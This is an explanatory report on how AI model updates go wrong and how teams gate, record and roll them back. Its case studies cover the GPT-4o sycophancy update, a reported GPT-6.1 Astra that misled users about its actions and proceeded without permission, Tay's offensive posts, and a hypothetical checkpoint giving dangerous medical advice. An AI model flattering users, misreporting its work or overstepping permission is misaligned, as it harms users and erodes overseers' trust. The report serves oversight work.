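A company can also release a harmful update after some of its staff notice a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew it within days and published two accounts of the episode. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

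### What went into the GPT-4o update

OpenAI had released several major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers, then goes through reinforcement learning, which uses several reward signals to score its answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The weight on each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

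OpenAI's April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer's lead is

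0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

The candid answer scores higher in training than the flattering one as long as w, the weight given to what users like, is below one third. A change that raises w from 0 to 0.2 leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.08, so it passes when engineers test it alone. Two such changes together raise w to 0.4 and put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04.

OpenAI presents this explanation as an early assessment. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) likewise report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that staff blamed the heavy weight given to conversations users had liked. Their New York Times investigation was based on interviews with over 40 current and former employees.

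In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used thumbs ratings this way before. But other user feedback had already shaped GPT-4o. According to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima, OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices. A second Journal article, quoted in ziyunli's notes, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, adds that some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

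### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's offline tests covered areas such as maths, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. None of the tests it required before deployment measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines discouraged it and researchers there were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users who wanted help causing harm, so a model that praised an ordinary user's bad idea would pass them.

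The company then ran A/B tests, giving candidate versions to a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had supplied part of the training reward, so they were a poor check on that reward. If training had exploited people's weakness for flattery, the tests would have recorded an improvement.

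A short test can also miss a problem that builds up, since a compliment may please someone the first time and annoy them by the tenth. Rare harms are even harder to detect in an average. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users, too few to change the overall ratings much even if the new model treated all of them badly. Experiments with simulated users had already shown that a model can learn to treat a vulnerable minority differently.

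Before a launch, experienced staff also talk to each new model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some indicated that HH felt slightly off. The published accounts disagree about how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test, but a specific concern about sycophancy should have been harder to overrule than a sense that the model felt off.

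OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' objection because users had responded well to it in an A/B test. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, and Willison considers it the biggest mistake in the episode. The mistake was understandable, because the testers were few and their objection was subjective, while the A/B results came from many more people. But the A/B test measured whether users liked the model, so even a large sample couldn't show whether it behaved as OpenAI intended, which is what the testers were judging.

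### The rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one person mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

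The old prompt may have contributed to the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted it and found an instruction to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI could change the prompt in hours, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later noted that prompts affect a model's output less than further training does.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem either, because the version OpenAI restored, which dated from late March and was known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. Comparing HH with GG would therefore have understated how much GPT-4o had changed, much as the weekly traffic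 checks missed gradual poisoning.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was in service for only a few days, so it probably can't explain most of them. Case reports also can't establish how many of these people would have become ill without the chatbot. But these cases are a reason to take sycophancy seriously as a safety problem, including in the versions OpenAI kept.

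### How far this was a retraining loop

People decided to add the new reward signal for the GPT-4o update, started the training and launched the model, so the update was not self-triggered retraining. It did involve a feedback loop, because users' reactions to earlier answers became part of the training objective, and their approval of the resulting model helped to justify its release.

An automatic gate with the same offline tests and A/B measures would presumably have released HH too, and it would have lacked human review, the only check that caught the problem before release. The case therefore supports keeping human reviewers, provided they can stop a release even when the scores are good.

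### Whether OpenAI's new launch review has worked

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates.

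OpenAI was using the sycophancy tests by August 2025, when it released GPT-5. The company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training.

| Measurement | GPT-4o | Main GPT-5 model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on fixed test conversations | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| Sycophancy in live answers, free users | baseline | 69% lower |
| Sycophancy in live answers, paying users | baseline | 75% lower |

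OpenAI trained the model to improve this kind of score, so a better score on fixed conversations is to be expected. The live figures are more convincing because they come from a random sample of real answers, though OpenAI calls them preliminary. They are also compatible with serious failures, such as those in the August results that Kirgis and colleagues used as their baseline for a GPT-5 chat model. OpenAI later checked its October update on new test sets, including one on emotional reliance.

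GPT-5 launched with a router, a program that chose which model should answer each message. The router was closer to self-triggered retraining than the GPT-4o update had been. OpenAI described it as "continuously trained" on signals that included users' preferences and their decisions to switch models. This training could change how cautious ChatGPT seems while the models that write the answers stay the same.

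Despite the new review, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and other creatures in metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that users could choose. Responses in this style made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to favour answers containing the creature words.

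The habit spread because training in one style also affected the others. As mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI then reused some model outputs as training examples, which created a feedback loop. The company removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

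Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a more dangerous habit could spread in the same way. Staff first measured the goblin habit because a safety researcher happened to notice the words and asked for a check to include them.

The clearest sign of a stricter review came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and pressed ahead without permission. It had also become less prone to laziness, so the company gave up a real improvement by cancelling the release. The decision shows that bad behaviour can block a launch, but OpenAI had test results to support it. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the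 model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. The case therefore did not test the harder promise, to block a launch on testers' impressions alone when the scores are good.

The commercial pressure to please users has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an internal memo from October 2025 with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that Altman asked staff in December to make "better use of user signals". Such signals are the kind of data that caused trouble in April, though using them need not mean more flattery.

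Users may also resist losing a model that flatters them. When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected so strongly that it quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI retired the model partly because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

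### Microsoft's Tay

In a much older example, users changed, or seemed to change, the behaviour of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in real-time machine learning. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*).

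Within hours, Tay began repeating users' offensive messages and then wrote racist and political posts of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. A spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised.

Microsoft's explanation doesn't establish how much Tay had learned. A chatbot can repeat a message on request without learning anything, store users' phrases and reuse them in later conversations, or update its weights. Offensive posts that no user had dictated might have come from either kind of learning, or from Microsoft's original training text. Engineers could have narrowed down the cause by sending the same messages from a new account to the launch version and the withdrawn version. If both had given equally offensive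 answers, learning from Twitter would not have been the cause. Without such a comparison, Tay is weak evidence about retraining, although it is good evidence that the public will attack a chatbot.

According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally re-released Tay on 30 March while testing it, and the bot posted about drugs before the company shut it down again. A team that withdraws a model therefore also needs to control which people and software can put it back into service.

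### Worse answers without retraining

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Someone who had followed the GPT-4o story might have suspected a bad update, but the cause was three infrastructure faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's postmortem:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. The peak of 16% of Sonnet 4 requests came from this fault, in one hour on 31 August.
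- A wrong setting on one type of server corrupted some of the text that three models produced, starting on 25 August.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, disrupted the selection of likely next words. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the faults produced different symptoms at different rates on each, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. One Sonnet 4 fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to the company's status notes, quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025).

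To rule out retraining in a case like this, a team needs proof that the weights stayed the same. It can record a hash of each checkpoint, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. If the hash on 31 August matches the one from July, the team can look for other causes, for instance by sending identical prompts to the same checkpoint on each kind of hardware. The team also has to log which server and checkpoint handled each request, not just record hashes at release, because a routing error can send a request to the wrong server.

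Without this record, a team might respond to the change in behaviour by retraining the model. A pipeline that retrains when user ratings fall could even have trained the model on the corrupted answers, so that the errors continued after the server fault was fixed.

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes to the software around the model:

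| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March – 7 April | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Faulty deletion of earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March – 10 April | Claude forgot why it had taken earlier steps |
| Prompt instruction to write shorter answers | 16 – 20 April | Worse coding |

Anthropic quickly ruled out its API, which developers use to reach the models directly, and the systems that run the models. This narrowed the search to its own products, but the deletion fault still took more than a week to find. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test had missed it, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers. Staff were using different builds of Claude Code from those that customers had (InfoQ, 2026).

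The prompt instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the damage only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's prompt and to release riskier changes gradually.

Outsiders had better evidence than usual in this case. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. InfoQ says the reported symptoms closely match Anthropic's findings, although the postmortem doesn't confirm every claim.

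### Who had the warning signs

| Case | Earliest known sign | Who noticed | Why it didn't stop the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | The model felt off | Expert testers | OpenAI gave more weight to user approval |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | More creature words | Users and staff | It seemed minor, and the cause was unknown |
| Tay, 2016 | Offensive posts | The public | The bot was already live |
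| Claude, 2025 | Complaints about quality | Users | Mixed symptoms hid the causes |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Complaints about quality | Users | They looked like normal variation, and staff couldn't reproduce the faults |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Worse results on two evaluations | OpenAI's safety staff | It did stop the release |

The Astra case is the only one in which the warning came from a test that could count against the release, and the only one in which the company acted before the public was affected. The set of cases is small and uneven, since companies rarely announce the launches they cancel, but it suggests that companies take an impression more seriously once someone has turned it into a measurement.

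If OpenAI's testers thought HH validated users too readily, they could have given it a hundred bad business plans and counted how many it praised. Running the same plans through GG and an older version of GPT-4o would have shown whether the habit was new or had been growing for several updates. These tests would have delayed the launch, probably by days, and given the decision-makers a number to weigh against the A/B results.

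## Studies of practitioners and pipeline records: what can be reconstructed after an update

A team can compare a suspect model with its predecessors only if it has kept them and knows where each one came from. In an automated pipeline, the team has to get this information from lineage records, because nobody was watching most of the updates.

### Google's records of 450,000 models

In *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), Xin, Miao and colleagues analysed about four months of records from 3,000 pipelines at Google. The pipelines trained over 450,000 models for hundreds of teams in areas such as advertising, maps and video recommendations. The sample included only pipelines that had deployed at least one model.

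Pipelines updated their models seven times a day on average, but most trained about one model a day. A few very active pipelines raised the average, with 1.12% making over 100 updates a day.

Only a fifth to a quarter of the training runs led to a deployment, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Xin and colleagues tried to find out why the rest did not. The training code had changed since the previous run in about 16% of deployed runs and 15% of undeployed ones, so code changes explained little. Data changes also explained little. The records showed which models the pipelines had not deployed, but not why, so the researchers could only guess at the reasons from indirect signs.

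About half of the pipelines contained steps that could block a model because of faulty data or poor results. Other teams may have run their checks outside the pipeline. Analysing and validating data and models took about 35% of the computing, more than training did.

These figures predate the spread of large language models, and few companies run pipelines at Google's scale. But the way Google recorded its pipelines is still instructive.

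### How provenance helps with debugging

Provenance is the record of what produced something and from which inputs. Google's software automatically stores it as a graph linking each step that ran to the data and models it used or produced. If a model starts recommending odd videos, an engineer can follow the links back to its training run, then to the data, then to the step that prepared the data. If the cause was a faulty join between two tables, a typical cause of Google's pipeline outages, the join would be on that path.

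The engineer can also follow the links forward. If a pipeline retrains every day on the last seven days of data, one corrupted day enters seven successive models, so going back one version may restore another affected model. In Google's records, consecutive runs shared on average about two thirds of their data batches, partly because teams trained several models on the same data to compare them.

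Dates are a poor substitute for these links. On average, a run took 168 hours and deployments were about 40 hours apart, so runs probably often overlapped, and the newest model wasn't necessarily trained on the newest data.

Some of the graphs had almost 7,000 nodes, and Xin and colleagues divided them into smaller graphs with one model in each. Where a model had started from an earlier model's weights, they cut the link between the two. This suited their statistical analysis, but someone investigating a continually fine-tuned chatbot needs that link most.

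*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out that a graph of this kind gives little insight into how individual examples affected training. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) argues for also logging the inputs and outputs of each step, so that engineers can ask new questions about past behaviour without collecting new data. This matters because a team can't predict what a future complaint will be about.

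### What engineers said in 2021 and 2022

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers responsible for models in live use. They recruited the engineers through professional contacts and online groups, and stopped when new interviews no longer changed the findings. Each interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes, and the researchers sorted passages from the transcripts by theme. A sample like this can be used to identify problems, but not to estimate how common they are.

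None of the engineers described a scientific procedure for deciding how often to retrain. Intervals ranged from an hour to several months, and teams usually chose them for convenience. One team's training took three to four hours, so the team started each run as soon as the last one finished.

Many participants added failures from live use to their test sets, which kept the tests relevant but also kept changing them. At one company, every engineer working on a particular model had a slightly different copy of the evaluation notebook. A logged score of 95% is hard to interpret if nobody knows which copy produced it.

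False alarms were a common complaint, and one engineer said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. This is partly because teams monitor so many columns of data. If a team monitors 100 columns and each has a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm each day is 63%. Tired engineers ignored or silenced the alerts. If the same alerts had triggered retraining, each false alarm would have produced a new checkpoint.

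When a model broke, engineers often switched to an older or simpler one. This restores service quickly but doesn't explain the fault. Explaining it sometimes depended on people who had left the company. One participant's colleagues avoided parts of a pipeline because the developer who understood them was gone.

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) reports from interviews that deployment and maintenance needed more human work than earlier stages. The researchers had expected them to need less.

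### More recent surveys and interviews

*Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* surveyed 91 people in 11 countries in 2025. While 77% monitored their live systems, only 47% relied mainly on automated methods. About 40% said finding and fixing a problem took three days or longer. A system that releases a checkpoint every five hours would release about 14 more in three days.

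Only one respondent named tracking model versions as a priority. This probably understates interest, because the questionnaire didn't list that answer and the respondent had to write it in. The sample was also fairly inexperienced, with just over half having worked on such systems for three years or less.

For *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), Shome, Cruz and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe between December 2024 and March 2025. They describe an "oversight debt" that teams build up while developing a model in a notebook, where a person runs the code piece by piece and sees each result. Once the code runs by itself, the team has to build substitutes for that person's attention.

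One participating team kept detailed records of which inputs had led to which predictions, so that it could investigate strange outputs later. Another tagged internet traffic that no model had served and used it for retraining. This gave the team data that no model had influenced, which is the kind needed under the theory of feedback loops.

Another participant described a near miss. To save time, developers had not told the operations team about their decisions. Someone then changed a database query, and the pipeline kept running while its results got worse. The participant thought the damage could have approached millions of euros. The company has since added automatic alerts for such discrepancies.

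None of these studies measured how often a team could trace a particular output to the update responsible, so it remains unclear how many companies could do it.

### How an audit trail is lost

An audit trail is a chronological record from which someone can work out what changed, when, and on whose authority. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that companies often have parts of this record, but scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads. Other parts disappear in the ordinary course of work.

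**Overwritten data.** A training job may select "all conversations from the last 30 days", which returns different conversations when run again a month later. Even with fixed dates, the records can change. At a music-streaming service, a subscriber who counted as active in May may turn out in June to have cancelled, and the corrected table no longer matches the one used in training. Saving the exact data used in training solves both problems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes DVC, a tool that ties each saved version of the code to the exact bytes of every input.

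**Unrecorded settings.** If an engineer changes a threshold through a web page, or a training job picks a random seed without saving it, the code's history shows no change.

Users' reactions in live data depended on what the model wrote at the time, and nobody can collect them again from the same people in the same situation. Even the same prompt may produce a different answer when repeated. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) attributes such differences to randomness in how models choose words, variation in outside services and changes in infrastructure.

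A log entry that gives the model as "latest" is correct when written, but it no longer identifies which model was used once "latest" points to another one. Datasets and software packages often have names that can be reassigned like this too.

During a canary release, two checkpoints serve users at once. If a request was logged without a checkpoint identifier, even the exact time of the answer is not enough to tell which one produced it.

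### A minimum record for one update

The table lists ten items that a team should save for each update. The example entries describe an invented chatbot that releases a checkpoint as often as every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer.

| Item | What to save | Entry for checkpoint 351 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and its reading | Condition, measured value, threshold | 50,012 new rated conversations; threshold 50,000 |
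| Data snapshot | Exact training set and its hash | Conversations from 24 May, with hash |
| Exclusions | Each filter and how much it removed | Spam filter: 1,204; health filter: 0 |
| Code and settings | Versions, training settings, random seed | Code version 88, seed 17 |
| Parent checkpoint | Identifier and hash of the starting weights | Checkpoint 350, with hash |
| Reward definition | Formula, weights, version | 80% main reward model, 20% user ratings |
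| Gate results | Every score, minimum and test version | Refusals 98.1%, minimum 97%, test set 12 |
| Approver or approving rule | A name, or the rule and the person who set it | Automatic rule 9, set by the head of safety |
| Deployment times | Start, end, share of traffic | 24 May, 12:40 to 17:40, all users |
| Identifier on each request | The checkpoint that answered | 351 |

Ojewale and colleagues include most of these items in some form in their framework, but they expect an explicit approval for each new version, which self-triggered retraining usually lacks. The record therefore has to name the rule the checkpoint passed and the person responsible for that rule.

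The record should also reveal tampering. Ojewale and colleagues' software adds a hash to every entry, computed from that entry and the previous hash. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches. But a person or an agent with full control of the log could rewrite everything and recompute all the hashes. Regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party makes such a rewrite detectable.

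### A complaint three weeks later

On 22 June a user complains that on 1 June the chatbot told them to stop taking a prescribed heart medicine. About 100 checkpoints have gone live since 1 June.

With the full record, investigators look up the request and find that checkpoint 390 answered it. They load that checkpoint with the original settings and repeat the prompt 100 times, because a single attempt could easily miss the fault. The checkpoint gives the dangerous advice 12 times. Checkpoint 326, the last reference model that a person approved, never gives it in 100 attempts.

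The behaviour therefore probably arose somewhere in the 64 updates between them. The investigators test the midpoint, checkpoint 358, and find the fault there too, so they next try 342, halfway between 326 and 358. Each test halves the range:

- 358: dangerous advice
- 342: none
- 350: none
- 354: dangerous advice
- 352: dangerous advice
- 351: dangerous advice

After six tests, the practitioners know that the fault first appeared in checkpoint 351. They compare its record with those of earlier checkpoints and notice that the health filter, which normally removes about 900 conversations, removed none. Someone had renamed the category that the filter looked for.

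This is a strong lead but not proof, because an audit trail shows the order of events, not their cause, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. The investigators can retrain from checkpoint 350 with and without the 900 conversations, using several random seeds because Cao and colleagues found that the seed alone can noticeably change how often a model refuses. If the dangerous advice appears only when the conversations are included, that is good evidence that they caused it. The investigators can also test the current model and use the request log to count how many people received answers from affected checkpoints.

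The halving method assumes that the fault appeared in one update and stayed. If the rate had risen gradually over 30 updates, no single update would have caused the increase, and the investigators would have to measure the rate at many checkpoints and look for a trend.

Without the record, the investigation may stop almost immediately. If the user remembers only the date, any of five or six checkpoints could have given the answer. If the company keeps only its last ten checkpoints, it will have deleted all of those weeks ago. The investigators can test the current model, but if it answers safely, they can't tell whether a later update removed the fault or the fault remains but rarely appears.

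Better forensic methods would recover only part of what is missing. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to check which model came from which, given partial access to the models. This could help if the company had saved the weights but hadn't recorded which model each version came from. It wouldn't recover the filter's count or the name of the person who set the rule.

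Keeping the checkpoints is affordable for small models. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so 100 checkpoints need 1.6 terabytes. For a model with a trillion parameters, 100 checkpoints would need 200 terabytes, and its owners might reasonably keep every checkpoint for a couple of months and after that only one from each day.

### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

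The snapshot that makes this investigation possible contains people's conversations. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a course hosted on a European Commission website, explains that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, organisations shouldn't keep personal data longer than necessary and people can ask for it to be erased. If the chatbot's owner deletes training data after 14 days, the snapshot from 24 May is gone by 7 June, two weeks before the complaint arrives. One of Shome and colleagues' participants handled client data so sensitive that the team stored none of it and relied on users' feedback to notice problems.

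Hashes only partly resolve this conflict. A hash can confirm that a file is the one used in training, but only if someone still has the file. If the company has one hash for the whole snapshot, deleting a single conversation stops the snapshot from matching. With a separate hash for each conversation, the other 49,972 conversations still match after 40 deletions, and the list of hashes shows that 40 are missing.

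A hash can also reveal the original data if that data is short. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can hash them all and find the one that matches. It is safer to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and hash the encrypted version. To delete the data, the company destroys the key. Nobody can then read the data, even in backups, but the hash still matches the encrypted version.

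The company could also keep a random 1% of each training set, drawn from users who consent. If those users are typical, the sample would contain about nine of the 900 health conversations, probably enough to expose the broken filter. The sample would be much less useful for detecting poisoning. If an attacker had planted ten examples, a 1% sample would miss all of them about 90% of the time, and an attacker would have no reason to consent to being sampled.

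Deletion records help explain missing data. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* recommends recording what the organisation deleted, when, and who authorised it. An investigator who finds 40 conversations missing can then tell whether they were deleted properly or to hide evidence, provided the record identifies them by number without repeating their contents.

Deleting the snapshot may still leave memorised personal data in the weights. According to the course, data protection rules may therefore apply to the model file itself, including old checkpoints that a company keeps for rollback or audit. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular examples without retraining from scratch, but it remains difficult. To find the affected checkpoints, a company needs the same lineage records that it needs for an audit. By 22 June,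 about 140 checkpoints descend from number 351, and without those records the company couldn't tell which of them might have memorised a conversation from 24 May.

Most of the minimum record contains little personal data, so a company can keep it much longer than the conversations. Google's researchers had only summaries of the data, such as the distribution of each numerical feature over ten bins, and could still follow each model's history. With the chatbot's snapshot gone but its checkpoints and other records intact, the investigators could take the prompt from the user's complaint, trace the fault to checkpoint 351 and see that the health filter had removed nothing. They couldn't confirm the cause by reading the 900 conversations or retraining the model with them left out.

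## Tests of retraining gates, human review and rollback

With complete records, the chatbot's owners could trace the dangerous advice about heart medicine to checkpoint 351, but only weeks after the checkpoint's release. A gate should stop such a checkpoint before it reaches users, and a rollback should limit the harm if the gate fails. Most tests of gates and rollback together use small predictive models, whose predictions eventually prove right or wrong.

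### Three responses to a drift alarm

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, published in November 2026, Sadeghian and colleagues tested a system that retrains only if the detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the records in the training window have labels, and the current model has lost a set amount of accuracy. If there is an alarm but either of the other conditions isn't met, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model. If a retrained model does badly in a trial on live data, the system rolls it back.

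In the first stage of the trial, the new model handles a fifth of the records until 300 of its predictions have labels. In the second, it handles all the records until another 600 predictions have labels. Meanwhile, the old model makes predictions in the background. The system restores the old model if the new one falls too far behind it, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives corrupted data, or if the labels don't arrive in time.

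The new model must then show some evidence of being better. The test counts only the records on which exactly one of the two models was right:

z = (n₁ − n₀) / √(n₁ + n₀)

Here n₁ is the number of cases that only the new model got right, and n₀ is the number that only the old model got right. The system promotes the new model if z is at least 1. For example, if n₀ is 30, an n₁ of 40 is enough because z is about 1.2, but an n₁ of 35 is not because z is about 0.6. This threshold is low, since a new model no better than the old one would reach it about 16% of the time.

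A separate filter checks incoming data before the drift detector uses it. It flags averages far from normal, too many missing entries, readings that have stopped changing and unusual jumps between records. The model still makes predictions for the flagged records, but the detector never receives them, because they would stay in its memory and keep causing false alarms after a rollback. The filter updates its baseline only with records that pass. This keeps out obvious corruption, but an attacker who stayed just inside the limits might still shift the baseline. The filter caught 99.9% of blatantly corrupted records but only 0.5% of those the researchers designed to evade it.

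After a rollback, the system waits before retraining to avoid repeating the same mistake. If corrupted data caused the rollback, it waits for 200 clean records in a row, up to a maximum of 5,000 records. If poor performance caused the rollback, it waits for 1,500 records, but can end the wait early if accuracy collapses while the data are clean and labelled.

The first test of these waits was inconclusive, so the researchers built a stream in which real drift soon followed a burst of corruption. In all 30 runs, the version with a single wait of 5,000 records was still locked when the drift arrived, while the version with two kinds of wait had resumed. Accuracy was 67.0% with two kinds of wait and 62.5% with one. However, both versions would have been locked if the drift had come 200 records earlier, so the test shows that the design can help without measuring how often it would.

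### Results against retraining on every alarm

The test used 13 data streams. Eight were unaltered real data, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensor readings, and five were real streams with added drift or corruption. The main comparison was with a policy that retrains the model and deploys it after every alarm.

When one retraining carried the same penalty as one wrong prediction, the three-response system did clearly better on three streams and worse on eight, with no meaningful difference on the other two. The table shows four of these results, with each score (correct predictions minus penalties) as a share of all predictions.

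| Data stream | Three responses | Retrain on every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Insect sensors, sudden changes | 53.4% | 52.6% |
| Electricity prices, corruption then drift | 69.1% | 68.6% |
| Forest cover | 64.1% | 69.1% |
| Flight delays | 56.0% | 61.4% |

The win on the electricity stream turned into a loss when the researchers used a different kind of model.

Removing the live trial, which also removed the possibility of rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams, because the trial had rejected many models that would have helped. On a stream with subtle corruption, the system rolled back in 22 of 30 runs after the corruption began, but it still finished far behind the simpler policy.

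The system did better when the score penalized retraining heavily. On four streams, it beat retraining on every alarm, retraining on a schedule and not retraining at all across a range of penalties. The range began where one retraining counted as much as 41 to 237 wrong predictions, depending on the stream. Before the added drift or corruption began, the system also retrained only between an eighth and a third as often as the alarm-driven policy. This has little effect on the score when the penalty is small. It could matter more in an alignment-relevant system, since each update is another chance to weaken a safeguard.

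### DARE, a policy that learns when to wait

DARE, the system in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (also November 2026), improves the trigger instead of the gate. After each batch of 200 records, it chooses whether to fine-tune the model or defer. Its main test was predicting which flights would arrive more than 15 minutes late.

A policy might look efficient just because it rarely updates, so the researchers compared DARE with a fixed schedule that updated about as often, once every 64 batches. They report that DARE's predictions were better and that its updates took 30.6% less computing time. The time saving probably doesn't come from better decisions, because both policies ran the same update routine about nine times and the difference was about a tenth of a second.

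The predictions were also poor in absolute terms. DARE's F1 score, which combines how many late flights the model catches with how often its warnings are right, was 0.21, against 0.17 for a schedule that updated six times as often. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so a rule that called every flight late would have scored about 0.30. DARE's balanced accuracy was 50.6%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, so the test is weak evidence about how to maintain a model that predicts well.

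In a further test, the researchers rewarded DARE for accuracy instead of F1. It made 169 updates instead of 8, and its F1 score fell from 0.23 to 0.18. If a team lets software learn when to retrain, someone therefore also needs to check the reward it learns from.

Neither paper tested refusals, honesty or any other learned safeguard. Both used tabular data with known answers. A chatbot's harmful answer may never be labeled, and a gate that relies on labels could not count it.

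### Small losses that add up

A gate also needs a standard of comparison. If it compares each new checkpoint only with the model in service, small losses can add up without any checkpoint failing. A system that releases a checkpoint every five hours releases 144 in 30 days. If each may score 0.1 percentage points below its predecessor, the total loss can reach 14.4 points. A chatbot that refused 98% of a set of harmful requests at the start of the month could refuse 83.6% at the end.

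If the gate also requires every checkpoint to stay within one point of a fixed reference model, the decline stops after about ten updates, or roughly two days.

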